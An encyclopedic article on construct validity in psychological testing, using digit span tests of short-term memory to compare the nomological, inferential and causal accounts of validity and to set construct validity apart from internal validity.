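# Construct validity: whether a test measures the hidden cognitive capacity it claims to measure

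## Scores, hidden capacities and the inference between them

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score reflects the attribute that the test's makers say it measures. The term comes from psychology, where many attributes of interest, such as memory, attention, intelligence and anxiety, cannot be observed directly. A psychologist sets a task, records the answers and infers something about the person from them. Construct validity concerns whether that inference is sound. The same question arises in artificial intelligence, where developers infer a system's general abilities from its results on a set of test problems.

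The term "construct validity" dates from the early 1950s. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what test developers should investigate before publishing a test, and found that the usual checks did not fit tests of hidden traits. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, then developed the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), the starting point for most later discussion. The paper defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test ...".

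### From recorded answers to "a good short-term memory"

In the digit span test, an examiner reads out increasingly long lists of digits, one digit per second, and the person repeats each list in the same order. The version in the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a widely used battery of tests, has two lists at each length from two to nine digits, and the examiner stops once the person fails both lists of one length. Jones and Macken (2015), in *Questioning short-term memory and its measurement*, call digit span the standard test of verbal short-term memory, which holds a small amount of spoken or written material for a few seconds. When they searched Google Scholar, they found the test's name at least sixteen times as often as that of any rival measure.

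Suppose a woman correctly repeats a list of seven digits but fails both lists of eight. An examiner might report that she can hold seven items and has a good short-term memory. Inferring this from her answers takes several steps, each of which relies on an assumption.

Examiners usually mark a list as right only if every digit is in its place, so a person who swaps two digits out of eight gets the same mark as one who says nothing. This rule treats the two failures as equally informative about memory. Some examiners give partial credit instead, an option mentioned in the test description in *Comparison of ziprasidone and olanzapine on cognitive function in patients with schizophrenia* (2025). The marks also depend on how the examiner speaks. *Eight brain structures mediate the age-related alterations of the working memory* (2024) used a constant pitch because a varied pitch may help listeners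 group the digits and so inflate the score.

The "seven" in the woman's report depends partly on the scoring rule, because there are several ways to turn the marks into a number. Jones and Macken gave the test to 84 students and scored the same answers in two ways. The longest list recalled averaged 5.43 digits, and the number of lists recalled averaged 7.87. Woods and colleagues devised another rule, the "mean span", and reported in *Improving digit span assessment of short-term verbal memory* (2011) that it varied less, was more consistent between sessions and correlated more strongly with other tests than the traditional scores.

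Concluding from a span of seven digits that a person can hold seven items in mind assumes that digits can stand for anything the person might remember. Digits are a poor substitute for words. When Jones and Macken replaced each digit with a word of the same number of syllables and speech sounds, the students' average span fell from 5.43 to 4.45. Language also matters. In *Is the superior verbal memory span of Mandarin speakers due to faster rehearsal?*, Mattys, Baddeley and Trenkic (2017) compared 36 native speakers of English with 36 native speakers of Mandarin, all at a British university. Their word lists consisted of animal names.

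| Speakers and language of testing | Average digit span | Average word span |
|---|---|---|
| English speakers, in English | 6.94 | 5.20 |
| Mandarin speakers, in Mandarin | 8.84 | 7.17 |
| Mandarin speakers, in English | 5.77 | 4.02 |

The Mandarin speakers' scores differed by about three digits depending on the language in which they heard the list, but their memory capacity surely did not change between the two halves of the session.

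To judge whether a raw score is good, examiners compare it with norms, the scores of a reference group, often of the same age. The comparison is fair only if the person resembles that group in everything, apart from memory, that affects the score. In *Digits Across Languages*, Tee, Sung and colleagues (2025) examined 3,681 people aged 40 to 90 in fourteen language groups, who were healthy or had mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease. The digit-span cutoff that best picked out Alzheimer's disease was five in Italian and Turkish, six in English and French, and seven in Mandarin and Cantonese, so a span of six would look healthy in an Italian speaker but suspect in a Mandarin speaker.

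The last step, from a good score to a good memory, assumes that people score differently because their short-term memories differ. *Skill and Working Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1982) describes a counterexample, a college runner called S.F. who practised digit span for two years and improved from 7 digits to 82. He recoded the digits as running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a near-record time for the mile. His span for letters did not rise, and he never grouped more than three or four digits together. Chase and Ericsson concluded that his short-term memory still held three or four units and that he was storing nearly everything in long-term memory.

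S.F.'s 264 practice sessions make him an extreme case, but Jones and Macken argue that ordinary test-takers have had a milder form of the same training. People constantly meet arbitrary runs of digits in dates, telephone numbers and football results, but hardly ever meet arbitrary runs of words. In lists that mixed the two, students recalled isolated digits no better than isolated words (68% against 71%, a difference within chance), yet they recalled 57% of neighbouring pairs of digits and only 44% of neighbouring pairs of words. In a further experiment, 24 students recalled an average of 1.88 lists out of four when the lists contained digit pairs that are common in a large sample of British English, and 1.33 when the pairs were rarer. On this view, digit span partly measures what a person has learned about sequences of digits over a lifetime. The evidence is only suggestive, because the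 last experiment was small and, as Jones and Macken grant, no set of words matches the digits in every respect, since digits form a small, closely related family. Extra practice with numbers also cannot fully explain the Mandarin speakers' advantage, which extended to the names of animals.

Researchers do not agree on what to call the capacity behind the score, and three studies with nearly the same procedures give it three different names. The schizophrenia study describes the forward test, in which people repeat digits in the order they heard them, as a test of short-term memory. *Cognitive Load and Working Memory in Multimedia Video Podcasts* (2026) treats the longest list a student recalled as "working memory capacity", though working memory usually means the ability to hold material and do something with it at once. *The Relationship between Cognitive Performance and Quality of Life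 in Elite Athletes* (2022) says the forward test captures "the efficiency and capacity of attention".

Psychologists call short-term memory a **construct**, an attribute that a theory posits and a test aims to measure, but that nobody observes directly. An **indicator** is an answer or score that researchers take as a sign of the construct. An **operationalization** is the choice of a concrete task and scoring rule to stand for the construct. For example, lists of digits scored by the longest correct list are one operationalization of short-term memory, and lists of animal names scored by partial credit would be another.

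### The true score

Scores also wobble. The woman with a span of seven might manage six tomorrow after a bad night. The standard treatment of such wobble goes back to Francis Edgeworth, who proposed in 1888 that examiners borrow the theory of errors from astronomy. Borsboom, in *Measuring the Mind* (2005), credits the modern system of axioms to Melvin Novick in 1966 and its most influential exposition to Frederic Lord and Novick in 1968. Its central equation is

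X = T + E,

where X is the score a person gets, T the "true score" and E the error.

The term "true score" is misleading, because T is the average score a person would get over endless repetitions of the same test if nothing carried over from one repetition to the next. Real people learn, tire and remember, so Lord and Novick borrowed a thought experiment from the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, in which someone asks a Mr Brown whether he favours the United Nations, washes his brain, and asks again, over and over. The error E is the difference between the observed score X and T on a given occasion. Because of how T is defined, E averages out to zero and no data could ever show the equation X = T + E to be false. The equation has no term for memory or any other capacity the test is meant to measure.

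Across a group of people, the variance of the scores (the usual measure of how far they spread) splits into two parts, var(X) = var(T) + var(E). **Reliability** is the share that is not random error:

reliability = var(T) / var(X).

Researchers cannot observe T, but they can give the test twice. If each person's T stays the same, and the errors on the two occasions are equally large and unrelated to each other and to T, then the two sets of scores share only T. Their covariance equals var(T), and their correlation equals the reliability. *What Does the n-Back Task Measure as We Get Older?* (2018) reported correlations for forward digit span of 0.42 among middle-aged adults and 0.56 among older ones. Taken at face value, these figures mean that roughly half the variance in scores on a given day was noise, although the correlation also drops if some people really improve between sessions and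 others decline. Researchers can also compare two halves of a single sitting. *Chronotype, Time of Day, and Children's Cognitive Performance in Remote Neuropsychological Assessment* (2024) used this method and reported a reliability of 0.74 in children. Low reliability weakens a test's correlations with other measures, but statisticians can correct for this, so it can be less misleading than high reliability.

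Suppose a bathroom scale always reads five kilograms too high. A man who weighs 70 kilograms steps on it repeatedly and sees 75.1, 74.9 and 75.0. His true score on this scale is 75. The extra five kilograms are the same for everybody, so they add nothing to the variance, and the scale can have a reliability close to 1 while giving every user the wrong weight.

That scale still ranks people correctly. Now suppose each person always weighs in wearing the same outfit, some in sandals and others in boots and a heavy coat. The error differs from person to person but is stable for each of them, so it goes into T along with body weight, and further weighings will never separate the two. A test-taker's familiarity with runs of digits, or with the language of the test, affects their score in the same way.

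A change that makes a test worse can also make it more reliable. Suppose digit span has a variance of 1 and a reliability of 0.60 in some group, and a new score adds the number of letters in each person's surname to their span. If surname length has a variance of 4 and is uncorrelated with span, the total variance rises from 1 to 5. The stable variance rises from 0.6 to 4.6, because surnames do not change between sessions. Reliability therefore rises to 0.92, even though most of the variance in the new score comes from surname length.

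A true score belongs to one test. To represent what several tests have in common, psychologists use a **latent variable**, a mathematical stand-in for the construct that they estimate from several indicators. In the simplest models, each score equals a constant, plus the latent variable multiplied by a weight for that test, plus whatever is peculiar to the test. Surname length would drop out of such a model because it has nothing in common with other measures of memory. The equations fit equally well whatever the latent variable is called, so calling it "memory" is an interpretation. Spans for digits, letters and words might correlate because all of them draw on short-term memory, or because people who speak quickly can rehearse any list faster. Mattys and colleagues did find that faster articulation was associated with longer spans.

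### Why nobody can check the score against memory itself

Anyone can check whether a scale is faulty by putting a 20-kilogram weight on it, but psychologists have no memory of known size against which to check a digit span test. They can only compare its scores with other indicators, such as another memory test, a teacher's opinion or a patient's complaints about forgetting, and the link between each of these and memory is also open to doubt.

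Cronbach and Meehl use the example of "compulsive rigidity" to show that the standard used to check a test may measure a trait no better than the test does. A researcher wants to know whether patients who count the dots when copying a certain figure are rigid, and checks this against psychiatrists' ratings of rigidity. One patient does not count the dots, yet his psychiatrist has rated him as rigid. Asked why, the psychiatrist recalls that the patient, though easy-going, leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter. Straightening a blotter is no better a sample of rigidity than counting dots, so the rating seemed to be the standard only because the researcher had chosen to use it as one.

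Psychologists can come to trust a test over the judgements first used to validate it. Cronbach and Meehl write that Alfred Binet's intelligence scale first won acceptance because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgements, and that psychologists would have rejected it otherwise. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that he was stupid, psychologists trusted the test and looked for what had misled the teachers or held the child back.

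### Defining the question away

One way to avoid inferring a hidden capacity from a score is operationism, the doctrine that a scientific concept means no more than the procedure for measuring it. Short-term memory would then be defined as whatever the digit span test measures, so it would make no sense to ask whether the test measures short-term memory.

The drawback of strict operationism is that every change of procedure defines a new concept. Jones and Macken showed digits on a screen, spelled out as words, and had students click on buttons in the right order. Mattys and colleagues played recordings, had people answer aloud, and scored the answers differently. The average digit span was 5.43 in one study and 6.94 in the other. A strict operationist cannot treat these as two estimates of the same capacity, because each procedure defines its own. Tests with letters, with animal names or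 in Mandarin would define still more. The operationist would also have to conclude that S.F.'s short-term memory had grown more than tenfold, rather than that he had found a way around its limits.

Some operationists allowed researchers to treat two tests as one variable if the new test predicts scores on the old one. Cronbach and Meehl reply that this is safe only when the tests correlate so highly that almost no reliable variance is left over in either. Otherwise, psychologists must either keep every measure as a separate variable or argue about what the measures have in common, which operationism was meant to avoid. Researchers also seldom define their concepts so narrowly. Someone who studies hunger in animals may record the hours since the last feeding, but if by "hunger" she means the body's need for food, those hours are a poor measure, since an animal that has been running needs more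 food than one that has been asleep.

### Content and criteria

Cronbach and Meehl distinguish three ways that psychologists validated tests before anyone spoke of construct validity. **Content validity** is how well a test's items sample the whole range of tasks the tester is interested in, as a spelling test might sample the words in a year's syllabus. **Predictive validity** is how well the score predicts a later outcome, such as success in a job. **Concurrent validity** is how well the score agrees with another measure taken at about the same time, such as a psychiatric diagnosis. The last two are forms of **criterion validity**, because in each the tester correlates the score with a chosen outcome, called the criterion.

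When people agree on the outcome they want to predict, they can judge a test by how well it predicts that outcome. An employer who finds that a block-moving test picks out good workers need not care what the test measures. A language school could use digit span the same way, since Mattys and colleagues note that people with short spans tend to have more trouble learning a second language. But this does not establish what digit span measures. The test would predict language learning about as well if it reflected a talent for learning sequences, as Jones and Macken suspect, because learning a language also requires that talent.

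Agreement with an established memory test is evidence of validity only if the established test is itself valid. Cronbach and Meehl borrow the phrase "infinite frustration" for the attempt to justify each criterion by a more ultimate one. Content validity requires an agreed list of everything that counts as a short-term memory task, and deciding whether to include memory for faces, melodies or the way to the station already takes a theory of what short-term memory is. For constructs with no accepted criterion or range of content, Cronbach and Meehl proposed judging a test by whether its scores behave as the theory of the construct predicts. These predictions come from what they called a nomological network, a set of laws linking constructs to one another and to observations.

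## What construct validity means: three accounts

Theorists still defend three answers to the question of what makes a test valid. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) calls them the nomological, inferential and causal accounts. On Cronbach and Meehl's nomological account, a test is valid if its scores fit the pattern that a theory predicts. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane's inferential account applies "valid" to what people conclude from scores and do with them. Denny Borsboom and his colleagues defend the causal account, on which a test is valid only if the attribute it claims to measure exists and affects the scores.

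### The nomological account

Cronbach and Meehl's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. To explain scientifically what something is, a researcher states the laws, exact or merely statistical, that make up its nomological network.
2. A construct is acceptable in science only if at least some of the laws in its network involve observations.
3. The claim that a test measures a construct adds a link between that construct and the scores. The enlarged network then yields predictions about how the scores will relate to other observations.
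4. If the predictions come true, researchers have a reason to keep the claim. The reason is stronger if the predictions are numerous and unlike one another.

A test is therefore valid for a construct to the extent that its scores behave as the network predicts. Two very different procedures can also measure the same thing. Physicists measure the heat of the sun and of a gas in a room in entirely different ways, but they call both "temperature" because their theory ties both measurements to one quantity.

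Cronbach and Meehl illustrate the method with an imaginary "test X". Students' scores on it correlate .50 with how much their palms sweat when a researcher tells them they have failed a psychology exam. Someone who only wants to predict sweating doesn't need to explain the correlation. But a researcher who claims that test X measures proneness to anxiety has to deal with other explanations, such as that it measures academic aspiration and ambitious students sweat more. Cronbach and Meehl therefore add further results.

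| Further observation | Result |
|---|---|
| Test X and fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the student is | correlation of .45 |
| Test X and loss of intellectual efficiency under painful electric shocks | correlation of .55 |
| Test X and the Taylor Anxiety scale, an existing test | correlation of .68 |
| Sweating over failure in psychology and sweating over failure in mathematics | correlation of .60 |
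| Average test X scores of four groups, from highest to lowest | anxiety state, reactive depression, "normal", psychopathic personality |
| Test X and social class, vocational aim or value-orientation | negligible correlations |

No single figure here is decisive. Even with a correlation of .68, test X and the Taylor scale share less than half of their variance (.68² is about .46), and test X shares only about a fifth with the ratings of tenseness. The support for the anxiety interpretation comes from the results taken together. If test X measured ambition, there would be no obvious reason for high scorers to think less clearly during electric shocks, and one would expect scores to be related to students' career plans. Cronbach and Meehl conclude that the researcher can have "substantial confidence" in the anxiety interpretation, provided that the current theory of anxiety accounts for all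 the positive correlations and predicts none where she found none.

Ruling out academic aspiration as an explanation also takes some theory. The negligible correlation with social class counts against aspiration only if aspiration varies with social class, and a critic who doubts this can keep the rival explanation.

Once many kinds of evidence support a test, psychologists may trust it more than the criterion they first used to check it. Cronbach and Meehl compare this to the history of the thermometer. People first formed the idea of temperature because some objects feel hotter than others, so touch was the original standard. They then found that mercury expands in things that feel hot, and that different observers agree on the reading. The thermometer also revealed regularities that people had not detected by touch. Samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading, and the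 pressure of a gas rose almost linearly with the reading. Finally, physicists worked out the kinetic theory, which explains heat by the motion of particles too small to see and also explains why mercury expands. People now trust a thermometer's reading even when the room feels colder.

Cronbach and Meehl think Binet's intelligence scale came to be trusted over teachers' judgements in the same way. The comparison makes the scale look better supported than it was, because intelligence testers had correlations but no theory like the kinetic theory to explain how a child's intelligence produced the right answers.

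A construct's meaning can also change as its network grows. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychologist who builds an intelligence test from seven subtests, ranging from vocabulary to reaction time. Only vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities correlate with one another, so he decides that intelligence is skill with words. Then a block puzzle that the examiner explains in mime turns out to be closely related to the same four subtests, and he has to reconsider his definition. Psychologists can also disagree about a construct's meaning at the same time. If one uses "aggressiveness" for open attacks on other people and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence may convince the second that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it does not.

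### Vague networks and failed predictions

Few psychological laws are precise enough to identify a single construct. Suppose a theory's only claim is that intelligence goes with more general knowledge and less criminal behaviour. Borsboom objects that many other attributes fit this description. Years of schooling might be one. If "intelligence" gets its meaning only from this network of laws, nothing in the theory makes the word refer to one of these attributes rather than another.

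Cronbach and Meehl admit that psychologists will not know exactly what anxiety is until they know all the laws that involve it. One of their examples shows how loose such a network of laws can be. The "psychopathic deviate" scale of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a widely used personality test, was developed on hospital patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Later studies found high scores among hunters who had carelessly shot someone, Broadway actors, and school pupils whose classmates considered them irresponsible. Supervisors considered high-scoring nurses unafraid of mental patients. Cronbach and Meehl count these findings in the scale's favour because any clinician who knew the scale would have guessed them. They describe the theory behind such guesses as "admittedly sketchy (but far from vacuous)". However, a theory that covers both careless hunters and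 actors might have fitted many other groups just as easily.

Hathcoat (2013), in *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment*, reports a relative consensus that education and the social sciences have not found networks of the kind Cronbach and Meehl described. Freiesleben replies that researchers may simply have failed to carry out the idea, since it is hard to test the same people on many constructs. This is a fair defence of the idea, but it is little help to someone who has to decide now whether a memory test is valid.

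The nomological account also gives no simple rule for interpreting a failed prediction. Cronbach and Meehl list three possible explanations: the test does not measure the construct, the theory is wrong, or the study was a poor test of the prediction. In their example, the orthodox psychiatric theory of the day linked paranoia to homosexuality, and some clinicians looked for signs of homosexuality in patients' responses to Rorschach inkblots. If paranoid patients showed no more of these signs than other people, the signs might not measure homosexuality, or the theory might be wrong.

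Cronbach and Meehl advise researchers to blame whichever has less independent support, the test or the theory. If plenty of other evidence confirms the theory, the researcher should give up the test, and if the test has a long record of success, she should revise the theory. Either way, she needs fresh data before she can trust the change, and clinicians should meanwhile treat the failure as a "stop sign". Every science faces this problem, but vague theories make it worse because a researcher can always add another condition to the theory instead of giving up the test.

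### The inferential account

Cronbach and Meehl remarked in passing that a researcher validates "only a principle for making inferences", and not a test. For Messick and Kane, this is the central point. Shepard, in *Evaluating Test Validity*, describes a landmark chapter that Messick published in 1989 as the culmination of a decade of rapid change in validity theory. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, gives a shorter statement of the view, which comes down to this:

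1. A score depends on the questions, the person who answers them and the setting, so its meaning does not belong to the test alone.
2. People who use a score interpret it, and often act on their interpretation.
3. Every such interpretation or action relies on assumptions, which evidence and theory may support strongly, weakly or not at all.

On this account, validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support what people conclude from scores and do with them. The same scores can be valid for one purpose but not another. Hathcoat imagines a twenty-question test on statistical hypothesis testing. A lecturer who only wants to know how well students have learned one course's material can compare the questions with its objectives and estimate how students would do on similar questions. A more ambitious interpretation of the same scores would need much stronger evidence.

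Messick identifies two main ways an interpretation of test scores can go wrong. **Construct underrepresentation** is a test's failure to cover important parts of the construct. A test of mathematical ability that consisted entirely of long division would have this fault. **Construct-irrelevant variance** is systematic variation in scores that comes from something other than the construct. For example, if some people wear boots and heavy coats on a bathroom scale, some of the variation in the readings comes from their clothing.

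Irrelevant variance can lower or raise a score. Messick calls the first effect construct-irrelevant difficulty, as when a history test uses such complicated language that poor readers get low marks for history they know. The second is construct-irrelevant easiness, as when a musician has already practised the piece in a sight-reading exam and gets a high mark that reveals little about her sight-reading.

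Whether a source of variance is irrelevant depends on the construct and on whether the test is used for prediction. Skill in explaining mathematical ideas might contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge. But when American mathematics teachers drew up standards for what they called "mathematical power", they included communication. If a technical test is used to predict performance in a job that requires both reading and technical knowledge, an employer may be glad that it also picks up reading skill.

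Messick brings all the older kinds of validity evidence under construct validity and sorts it into six aspects:

- The content aspect concerns whether the tasks are relevant to the construct and cover it.
- The substantive aspect concerns whether people really use the mental processes that the theory describes.
- The structural aspect concerns whether the scoring rule matches the structure of the construct.
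- The generalizability aspect concerns whether scores mean the same thing across tasks, settings and groups of people.
- The external aspect concerns whether scores relate to other measures as the theory predicts, which was Cronbach and Meehl's main interest.
- The consequential aspect concerns the effects of using the test, including any unfairness.

Messick holds that harm from using a test counts against its validity only when the harm comes from a flaw in the test. Suppose a selection test turns away more people from one group than from another. If this happens because the questions use needlessly difficult language, the harm comes from construct-irrelevant variance and counts against validity. If the groups really do differ in the relevant skill and the test measures that difference accurately, Messick regards the outcome as a problem for social policy.

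### Kane's chain of inferences

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, recommends starting by writing down every inference that leads from test takers' answers to the final conclusion or decision, along with the assumptions behind it. The tester then checks whether this argument is coherent and complete, and whether its assumptions are plausible.

The chain usually has four links. Kane's example, which Messick discusses, was a test used to place students in either calculus or a remedial algebra course. The wording below adapts the definitions in *Validation of educational assessments* to that case.

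| Link | What the college assumes | How it might check |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The marks capture what matters in each answer | Review the marking rules and train the markers |
| Generalization | Students would do about as well on other problems that the test could have included | Compare scores on different sets of problems |
| Extrapolation | Test scores reflect how well students use algebra outside the test | Compare scores with later work in calculus |
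| Decision | Students below the cutoff are better off in the remedial course | Compare how similar students fare in each course |

Generalization and extrapolation are easy to confuse. Generalization is an inference from a student's performance on the exam to their performance across what Kane calls the "universe of generalisation". *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* (2015) explains this as the range of tasks that the assessment might reasonably have included, given its syllabus. Extrapolation is an inference about performance outside that range, and it can fail even when generalization holds. For example, a student may do equally well on any set of exam-style algebra problems and still be unable to tell when a physics question calls for algebra.

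The method works only if the tester spots all the assumptions. Messick points out that Kane listed seven for the placement test but did not examine the use of a total score. When marks are added up, a student can make up for being very weak at some algebra skills by being excellent at others, even if calculus requires them all.

### Does the inferential account still ask what a test measures?

Critics often complain that Messick and Kane have stretched validity too far. Cizek argues in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that the word now covers two incompatible concerns, namely how well evidence supports an interpretation of the scores and how well it supports a particular use of them. A hospital might have excellent evidence that a test measures memory and still have no good reason to give it to every patient.

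Some of the aims that Messick combines also conflict. Borsboom notes that questions that measure the same attribute tend to correlate with one another, whereas a test predicts best when each question adds something new. Improving a test as a measure can therefore make it a worse predictor, and it is unclear how to combine the gain and the loss into one judgement of validity.

Borsboom also invents a "number test" whose only instruction is to write down a number between 70 and 130. He interprets the scores as measuring no psychological attribute. The evidence for this interpretation is excellent, so it is valid on the inferential account, even though the test measures nothing. The example is a little unfair, since Messick and Kane were concerned with interpretations that someone might want to use, but it shows that a well-supported interpretation is not the same as a successful measurement.

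Messick answers the charge of overreach by arguing that values have always been part of testing. Calling an attribute "intelligence" or "competence" already implies that more of it is better, and people act on such labels. This is a good reason to study the consequences of tests, but it does not explain why "validity" has to cover them.

The inferential account can still require evidence about what a test measures. A doctor who concludes that a patient has a poor memory has made a claim about memory, and Kane's method requires her to support it. But the method doesn't give her a theory of memory. Freiesleben makes this criticism and adds that Kane himself accepts the need for nomological networks when an interpretation involves a theoretical construct.

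### The causal account

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, offer a much narrower definition. The reasoning behind it is short:

1. Nobody can measure an attribute that does not exist.
2. If an attribute exists but differences in it make no difference to the scores, the test measures something else or nothing at all.
3. If the attribute exists and differences in it do produce differences in the scores, the test is sensitive to the attribute, which is all that measuring it requires.

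On the causal account, a test is valid for an attribute if and only if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. Validity is then a yes-or-no property of the test, separate from how precisely the test measures.

The causal account separates validity from the evidence for it. In *Validity and Truth*, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh compare this to the difference between a statement being true and someone verifying it. On the causal account, mercury thermometers measured temperature long before the kinetic theory, because heat was already making the mercury expand. On the nomological account, as physicists discovered more laws, the claim that thermometers measured temperature became better supported and "temperature" gained a fuller meaning.

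Borsboom insists on causation because a test can correlate with an attribute without measuring it. The loudness of thunder may correlate perfectly with the brightness of the lightning, since both depend on the size of the discharge and its distance, but a microphone does not measure brightness. Height and weight correlate at about .80 in the general population, but bathroom scales do not measure height. A test could likewise have all the correlations that a theory of memory predicts, yet measure something that usually accompanies a good memory instead of memory itself.

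It is difficult to show that a psychological attribute exists. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) argues that statistical models with latent variables make sense only if the variables stand for something real. If "memory" is only something a researcher constructs from test scores, it cannot also cause those scores. But the paper acknowledges that a model's good fit to the data does not prove that the attribute exists, because indefinitely many theories can explain the same data.

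Some useful constructs may not correspond to any single attribute. Borsboom's example is socio-economic status, which researchers put together from salary, education and neighbourhood. He would call the result an index, not a measurement. Hathcoat reports that Messick, by contrast, accepted that some useful constructs have no counterpart in reality. Nobody has established whether short-term memory is more like temperature or more like socio-economic status, so we cannot yet use the causal account to judge whether memory tests are valid.

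Borsboom can reply, correctly, that a definition may be right even if it is hard to tell when it applies. But to find out whether memory affects the scores, the tester still has to look for the correlations, group differences and experimental effects that Cronbach and Meehl recommended.

In another respect, the causal definition is lenient. Borsboom considers a gardener who judges the genetic quality of grass seed by the height of the grass. This test is valid because better seed produces taller grass. If someone mows half the lawn, the test also becomes a valid measure of where the mower has been. By the same reasoning, Borsboom accepts that intelligence tests are valid for dyslexia and motivation as well as intelligence. A test can therefore be valid for memory whether memory accounts for most of the differences in scores or hardly any.

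In *Validity and Truth*, Borsboom and colleagues find that whether IQ scores measure intelligence depends on the theory of measurement. The strictest theory requires numbers to mirror relations that people can observe directly, and by that standard IQ tests measure nothing. If "intelligence" just means the true score on the test, every test measures its own construct perfectly. Latent variable theory makes the question substantive, since the scores then have to depend on intelligence and on nothing else that is systematic. They find no compelling argument for choosing one theory over the others and conclude, to their own surprise, that the meaning of validity is partly a matter of choice.

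### Differences between people and processes within them

Borsboom and colleagues show that even if differences in intelligence cause differences in test scores, the usual statistical models do not support the conclusion that John's intelligence caused John's score.

They imagine that John has a .70 probability of answering an easy arithmetic question correctly. This might mean that John himself would get it right 70 per cent of the time, or that 70 per cent of people with his level of intelligence always get it right and the other 30 per cent never do. A single round of testing cannot distinguish the two. To find out, a researcher would have to ask John the same question repeatedly and wipe his memory each time, as in the story of Mr Brown and the United Nations.

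In 2015, Weinberger argued that a latent variable can be a cause only if changing it would change the scores of at least some individuals. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, answers that a person's place on such a variable is only a position relative to other people. If John is one standard deviation above average, about 84 per cent of the population are below him. He could fall to the average because he became less intelligent or because everyone else became more intelligent. Similarly, Vincenzo Nibali, who won the 2014 Tour de France, could have finished second because he rode more slowly or because a rival rode faster.

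Borsboom does not much like the position he defends. He grants that it accounts poorly for research on how antidepressants affect depression, since doctors want to know whether the drug changes the patient, not her rank among other people. The causal account is well supported when it explains why some people score higher than others. To explain how one person produced her answers, psychologists need a theory of what goes on in her mind, which they can't get from differences between people.

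### Three verdicts on a span of seven digits

The examiner says that the woman who correctly repeated seven digits but failed at eight has a good short-term memory. Whether her score is valid depends on which of the three accounts of construct validity we use.

A nomological theorist begins with a theory, such as that people have a small short-term store that briefly holds any kind of material. Digit span should then correlate with spans for letters and words, and enlarging the store should improve all of them. S.F., the runner who trained himself to repeat 82 digits, improved only on digits. Chase and Ericsson took this to mean that his score no longer measured short-term memory. It could also mean that there is no all-purpose store, or that someone with two years of practice is a poor guide to ordinary test-takers. Jones and Macken found that students recall common pairs of digits more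 easily, which makes it harder to dismiss S.F. as an exception. A theorist can accommodate both findings by adding to the network a law that long-term knowledge helps short-term recall. Digit span then fits the network again, but the examiner can no longer read the woman's score as simply the size of her store.

Under the inferential account, we assess each conclusion the examiner might draw separately. The conclusion that the woman repeated seven digits requires only correct scoring. It is less certain that she would usually manage about seven, because people's spans vary between sessions. The claim that she can hold seven items of any kind fails at the extrapolation link, because people remember fewer words than digits. To decide that she needs no further tests for dementia, the examiner must also use a cutoff that suits her language. Messick's two threats apply as well. Digit span leaves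 out memory for faces and melodies, which matters if the construct includes them. The test is also easier for people who recognize familiar digit sequences and harder for people who hear the digits in a second language, for reasons unrelated to the construct.

On the causal account, digit span is a valid test of a short-term store if people differ in that store and those differences affect their spans. This holds even though practice and language also affect spans. S.F.'s case does not show that the test is invalid, because differences between people who have never practised could still come largely from differences in their stores.

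The accounts come apart most clearly in hypothetical cases where the facts are known.

| Suppose that... | Nomological account | Inferential account | Causal account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real store affects span, but noise and familiarity with digits affect it far more | Weak support, because the predicted correlations will be low | Too weak for conclusions about one person | Valid |
| No store exists, but attention, practice and speed of rehearsal together produce every correlation that the theory predicts | Valid | Valid for some uses, such as screening, if they work | Invalid as a test of the store |
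| A real store strongly affects span, but a clinic applies an English cutoff to Mandarin speakers | Valid as a test of the store | The clinic's use is invalid | Valid, though the clinic uses it badly |

Freiesleben, who favours the nomological account for language models, mentions a proposal to treat the accounts as complementary. Nomological networks would supply the theory of the construct, inferential arguments would deal with practical use, and researchers would add a causal interpretation where they could. This division of labour works well. A psychologist can treat the existence of a short-term store as a hypothesis, use a network to derive predictions from it, and use Kane's chain to find out what else a clinic must know before it acts on a score.

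The accounts contradict one another in the second row of the table, so they cannot all be right about what "valid" means. A psychologist who does not believe in a short-term store can still use digit span to screen patients or predict how well they will learn a language, but she should not tell them that the test has measured the size of their short-term store.

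## How construct validity differs from internal validity

An experimenter who reports that sleep loss impairs memory is claiming that a night without sleep lowered people's scores on a memory test, and that those scores reflect memory. **Internal validity** is how well a study supports the first kind of claim, that one variable caused the observed change in another. Whether the scores reflect memory is a question of construct validity. An experiment can settle either question without settling the other.

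### Four questions about an experiment

The usual way of separating these questions goes back to the American psychologist Donald Campbell, who in 1957 defined internal validity as whether the treatment made a difference in a particular experiment, and external validity as which populations, settings and variables the effect could be generalized to. According to *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, a chapter of a 2002 textbook by Shadish, Cook and Campbell, he later recalled that students in the 1950s wrongly thought random assignment dealt with every threat to validity. He introduced external validity to draw attention to the threats that remained.

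In 1979, Cook and Campbell added statistical conclusion validity and construct validity to the existing pair, internal and external validity. Psychologists often used tests to measure the results of experiments, so critics were already asking what those tests measured. Shadish, Cook and Campbell's 2002 textbook, *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, kept the four types and matched each to a question.

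| Type of validity | Question | Asked of an experiment on sleep and recall |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical conclusion | How large and reliable is the association between the presumed cause and the effect? | Did the people who stayed awake really score lower, and by how much? |
| Internal | Is the association causal, or would it have appeared without the treatment? | Did the night awake lower their scores? |
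| Construct | Which general constructs do the people, settings, treatments and measurements represent? | Was it sleep loss that lowered the scores, and do the scores reflect memory? |
| External | Does the causal relationship hold for other people, settings, treatments and measurements? | Would shift workers show the same drop? |

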